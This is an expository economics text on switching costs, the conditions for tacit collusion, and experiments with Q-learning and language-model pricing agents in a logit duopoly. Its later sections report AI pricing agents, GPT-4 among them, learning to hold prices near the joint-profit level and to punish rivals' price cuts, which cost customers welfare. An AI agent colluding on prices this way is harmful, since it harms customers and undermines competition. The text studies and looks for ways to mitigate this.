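With r = 0.05 and k = 0.5, the markup is 2.2/β, or 10% more than when customers respond at once. Slow switching raises fees because a firm that raises its fee collects the extra revenue immediately but loses customers later. The effect is small unless customers reconsider very rarely. The markup rises by less than 0.5% if they reconsider once a month, and doubles if they reconsider once in twenty years.

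The formula holds only if fees are capped, because a provider that charges an enormous fee still collects it from every customer who has not yet reconsidered. In the example, any markup above 24/β would earn more than 2.2/β. The formula also depends on providers committing to their fees, because a provider free to change its fee every day could raise it sharply for one day and lose almost no customers.

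### When switching costs lower fees

Customers may also stay with a provider because switching is a nuisance. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, study a customer who chooses by the logit rule in every period but favours the previous seller by the switching cost, γ. With β = 1 and a unit cost of 0.5, the average price paid first falls as γ rises, and it exceeds its level at γ = 0 only when γ is above 4. At γ = 3, the customer stays loyal 77% of the time and still pays less on average than with no switching cost.

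Economists say a firm wants both to "harvest" loyal customers by charging them more and to "invest" in future loyalty by charging less now. The slow-switching model also contains both motives, but fees in it never fall below the usual level. To find out why the two kinds of inertia can move fees in opposite directions, we can put them into the same setting, with identical providers that commit to a fee and value next period's profit at δ times today's.

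Let ρ be the fraction of any lead in market share that survives into the next period. With slow switching, a fraction 1 − ρ of customers reconsider each period, so a small fee rise immediately loses (β/4)(1 − ρ) customers per unit. With switching costs, everyone chooses each period. At equal fees a customer stays with probability h = 1/(1 + exp(−βγ)), which makes ρ equal to 2h − 1, and the immediate loss is βh(1 − h), or (β/4)(1 − ρ²). In both cases a fraction ρ of each loss carries over to the next period, so the markups are

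slow switching: (2/β) × (1 − δρ)/(1 − ρ)

switching costs: (2/β) × (1 − δρ)/(1 − ρ²)

The table uses β = 1 and δ = 0.95.

| ρ | Markup with slow switching | Markup with switching costs | Switching cost γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2.10 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 0.75 | 2.30 | 1.31 | 1.95 |
| 0.90 | 2.90 | 1.53 | 2.94 |
| 0.98 | 6.90 | 3.48 | 4.60 |

Slow switching can raise or lower the markup, depending on whether customers still respond to today's fees. Customers who are not reconsidering ignore those fees, but customers with a moderate switching cost still compare them at every purchase. Because a customer lost today is harder to win back tomorrow, a high fee then costs the provider more than it would without loyalty. Switching costs raise the markup only when ρ exceeds δ, which here means a γ above 3.7. If providers care only about current profit, δ is zero and switching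 costs always raise the markup, as Dubé and colleagues also find for short-sighted firms.

In their model, fees can also depend on whom the customer last bought from. In *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, Cabral (2012) solves a two-seller version for a wide class of taste distributions and proves that the average price falls when switching costs are small and rises when they are large. The seller the customer last bought from charges more, and its rival charges less. When switching costs are small, these changes cancel out on average, but the average price still falls because both sellers subtract the discounted value of winning the customer from their prices.

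This result has limits. It requires fairly equal firms, as Cabral notes in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2009), because the harvesting changes no longer cancel out if one firm makes most of the sales. Dubé and colleagues find that when customers' choices have no noise, there are equilibria in which any switching cost raises the price above cost. Customers who look ahead may also avoid becoming locked in, but *Re-examining the effects of switching costs* concludes that switching costs still lower long-run prices unless customers are much more patient than firms.

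Dubé and colleagues estimated switching costs from purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine at 15% to 60% of the purchase price. In the 2009 journal version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, simulated prices were up to 18% lower with switching costs than without them. Prices in telephone markets fell when customers gained the right to keep their number, which seems to contradict this result. Shin and Sudhir reconcile the findings in their commentary by suggesting that long contracts may have put telephone markets in the range where switching costs raise prices. *Switching Beers?* reports the same U-shaped pattern for beer brands.

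### How patient colluding providers must be

In these models, firms set fees based on which customers each has, but not on each other's past fees. If they can respond to past fees, the threat of a return to lower fees can sustain much higher ones. For example, under a strategy called a grim trigger, both providers charge the joint-profit fee until one of them charges a different fee, then charge the one-shot equilibrium fee for ever.

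Let π_C be each provider's profit per period from colluding, π_D its profit from the best one-period undercut, and π_N its one-shot equilibrium profit. Colluding for ever is worth π_C/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good if

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_N)

In the baseline market with an outside option and β = 4, each provider earns 0.34 per period when both charge the joint-profit fee of 1.92. If one cuts its fee to 1.66, its share rises from 36% to 62% and it earns 0.41 in that period, but only 0.22 in each later period. Collusion therefore requires a discount factor of at least 0.39. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

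| β | Gain from undercutting once | Loss per period of punishment | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.115 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.186 | 0.283 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.284 | 0.372 | 0.43 |

More sensitive customers make undercutting more tempting, since a small discount wins more of them, but they also make punishment harsher, since the one-shot fee is closer to cost. From β = 1 to β = 20, the gain from undercutting grows thirteenfold and the loss from punishment fifteenfold, so the discount factor needed to sustain collusion hardly changes. This discount factor approaches 0.50 as β grows without limit, because an undercutter then doubles its profit for one period and earns nothing afterwards. Whether closer substitutes make collusion harder or easier also depends on the demand curve, as Tyagi (1999) found for firms that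 set quantities in *On the relationship between product substitutability and tacit collusion*.

These thresholds are all easy to meet. A provider that reviews its fee every week and discounts profit by 5% a year has a δ of about 0.999. Sustaining a lower collusive fee requires even less patience. At β = 4, two providers that both charge 1.70 earn 0.30 each and need a δ of only 0.17. Slow detection is a more serious obstacle. If a rival takes T periods to notice an undercut, δ^T must exceed the threshold, so with δ = 0.95 and β = 4 the providers can sustain the joint-profit fee if the delay is at most 18 periods.

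When the condition holds, collusion is possible but not guaranteed, because repeating the one-shot equilibrium forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Experiments with pricing software test which outcome sellers reach.

### Q-learning in the logit duopoly

Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a table of values, one for every combination of the two prices charged last period and the price it might charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

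new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment and δ was 0.95. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random, and the probability of a random choice halved about every 173,000 periods. The 15 prices ran from just below the one-shot equilibrium to just above the joint-profit fee. The algorithms had no information about demand and could not communicate.

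The researchers measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% at the one-shot equilibrium and 100% at the joint-profit fee. The gain averaged 85% over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, so each algorithm earned about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.22 in the one-shot equilibrium. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. The average gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

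High prices alone do not show collusion, since they could come from algorithms that have failed to learn. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period after learning had finished. The other algorithm cut its price in the next period, and both then returned gradually to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, still above the one-shot fee of 1.47. The algorithm that undercut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

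This punishment is much milder than a grim trigger. The researchers never observed grim triggers, and they explain that because both algorithms were still trying random prices, one accidental cut would have trapped the pair in a price war. After a small forced cut, both prices fell further before they recovered, which would not happen if they were merely drifting back to their resting point.

Two controls support the same reading. When the algorithms could not remember past prices, and so could not punish, the profit gain was below 20%, and the coarse list of prices alone could account for 12%. When δ was 0.35, slightly below the grim-trigger threshold, the gain was 16%. However, the gain fell gradually as δ declined, starting when δ was still well above the threshold.

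### What changing the temperature did

Calvano and colleagues varied μ from 0.50 to 0 in their online appendix. The last two columns below combine their profit gains with the profits that the logit model implies.

| μ | Profit gain | Rival's price cut after an undercut | One-shot profit | Profit with the algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 86% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 85% | 13% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
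| 0.10 | 83% | 17% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 83% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 77% | 21% | 0 | 0.39 |

The profit gain hardly depends on μ, as one would expect if the discount factor needed to sustain collusion is always far below 0.95. As customers become more sensitive to price, firms are more tempted to undercut, but punishments also become harsher, which offsets the temptation.

Although the percentage is nearly constant, the algorithms add much more to each firm's profit at μ = 0.10 (0.23) than at μ = 0.50 (about 0.04). Each firm's profit is roughly a third or slightly more per period at every temperature tested, so greater price sensitivity does little to protect customers from these algorithms.

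### Learning time, exploration and design

The most common objection is that the algorithms take too long to learn. In the middle of the range of settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, and the main experiment took more than 1.5 million. At one price change a minute, 1.5 million periods would last almost three years. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the algorithms finish learning, and that firms can train their software in simulations first.

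Training in advance helps less than it would for a board game, because collusion depends on the partner. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* addresses this problem by never matching two agents that use the same policy or trained together.

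The results also depend on how the algorithms explore and how much they remember. Giving them two periods of memory instead of one reduced the profit gain to 57%, and punishment made undercutting unprofitable in only 44% of cases. Calvano and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the larger table, which the algorithms had too little time to explore. Letting the algorithms also choose prices down to just below cost reduced the gain to 61%. Starting every table entry at the same high value, which leads an algorithm to try every option in turn, raised the gain to 98%. Another exploration rule, which tries promising prices more often, produced the usual gain of 86% in under 400,000 periods, but undercutting was profitable in about one run in six.

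Algorithms that aim at long-run profit do not always learn to charge high prices. Bichler and colleagues found that PPO, a widely used learning method of this kind, moved towards the one-shot equilibrium with both differentiated and identical products. By contrast, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues show in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* that Q-learning, given enough time, can reach collusion even when firms cannot observe each other perfectly.

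There is less evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, which found that margins in local markets with two or three sellers rose once both firms had started using pricing algorithms. That is consistent with learned collusion, but margins alone do not show whether the software punished price cuts.

### Language models in the logit market

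Language models don't need a long training phase in the market. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the logit duopoly for 300 periods, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each copy received the recent history of prices and its own sales and profit, but not the demand formula. The researchers had first tested several models as monopolists and chosen GPT-4 because it priced well in that role.

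*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compared two versions of the instructions given to the pricing agents, with 21 runs of each. The first included a warning against undermining profitability. The second mentioned exploration and included a note that pricing below the competitor can increase sales. Prices exceeded the one-shot equilibrium with both versions and were higher with the first. Neither version mentioned collusion, so ordinary business language can change how much customers pay.

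Bichler and colleagues (October 2026) reproduced the high prices and then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Their index is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium price and 1 at the joint-profit price. It was about 1 in the original set-up, where the model receives the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and names one price every period.

Changing the form of the answer made almost no difference: the index stayed at about 1 when the model had to pick from 21 prices or give a probability for each. Changing the information the model received had a much larger effect. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the index, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. Doing both lowered it further. When the model also gave probabilities and updated them only every 50 periods, the index fell to 0.13. Shortening the raw history did not lower prices. The researchers ran each version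 only five times, and single runs varied widely, so the ranking of the effects is more reliable than their exact sizes.

The pattern fits the theory of punishment, since a seller that cannot observe its rival's price cannot easily respond to an undercut. The models' written notes also support this explanation. With raw histories and visible rival prices, 96% to 99% of the notes discussed the rival, for example by warning of a price war, compared with 3% to 6% with summaries and hidden prices. Bichler and colleagues acknowledge that such notes can misdescribe what produced a price. They also did not force one model to undercut and measure whether doing so was profitable, so the evidence for an effective threat of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning.

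High prices in the logit market also drive some customers away. Bichler and colleagues report that the original arrangement lost 12.9% of the welfare available at the one-shot equilibrium, compared with 0.8% for the arrangement with an index of 0.13. They seem to have treated noise as taste in calculating the 12.9%, because the log-sum formula gives a similar loss, 13.7%, for a move from the equilibrium to the joint-profit fee in the baseline market. If noise is error, the same move loses 23%, because the fraction of people served falls from 94% to 73% and each purchase is worth 1 more than it costs.

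Most of these experiments don't test the effect of β, because they keep μ at its baseline of 0.25, as does *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Bichler and colleagues come closest to testing it, through a comparison with a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer, which is the limit as β becomes very large.

### Language models when the cheaper seller takes all

In that market, the models given raw histories kept prices well above cost, though lower relative to the joint-profit level than under logit demand. Consumers kept 15% of the available surplus. Models that received summaries without the rival's price, and updated their own prices every 25 or 50 periods, competed prices down to nearly the lowest available level, leaving consumers with 95%. Perfectly price-sensitive customers therefore did not guarantee low prices, which was also the case for Q-learning at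 μ = 0.

Most conventional learning algorithms competed prices down. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination for 10 million periods. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. Two copies of UCB, which favours options it has tried less often, stayed close to the maximum price.

The outcome also depended on the opponent. Over 2,000 periods, a language model with summarised histories earned 71% to 72% of total profit against four conventional algorithms. It undercut them while they were still learning, so the firm that adopted it gained without raising prices. When a model with raw histories faced a simple rule that raised its price after a sale and lowered it otherwise, the model matched every increase, and both reached the maximum price within 21 periods. A faster algorithm that made full use of the rival's prices kept its own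 price slightly below the language model's and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods.

When two differently configured language models competed, one often held a high price while the other sold just below it. In one run where both received the rival's prices, total profit in the last 100 periods was 98% of the joint maximum, and the model that occasionally undercut took 66% of it. When that model no longer received its rival's price, the average price fell from 0.356 to 0.26, on a scale with a maximum of 0.36, but its share of profit rose to 71%. Hiding prices had been more effective when both models had the same configuration. Here the undercutting model could infer from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so it doesn't show how often this happens.
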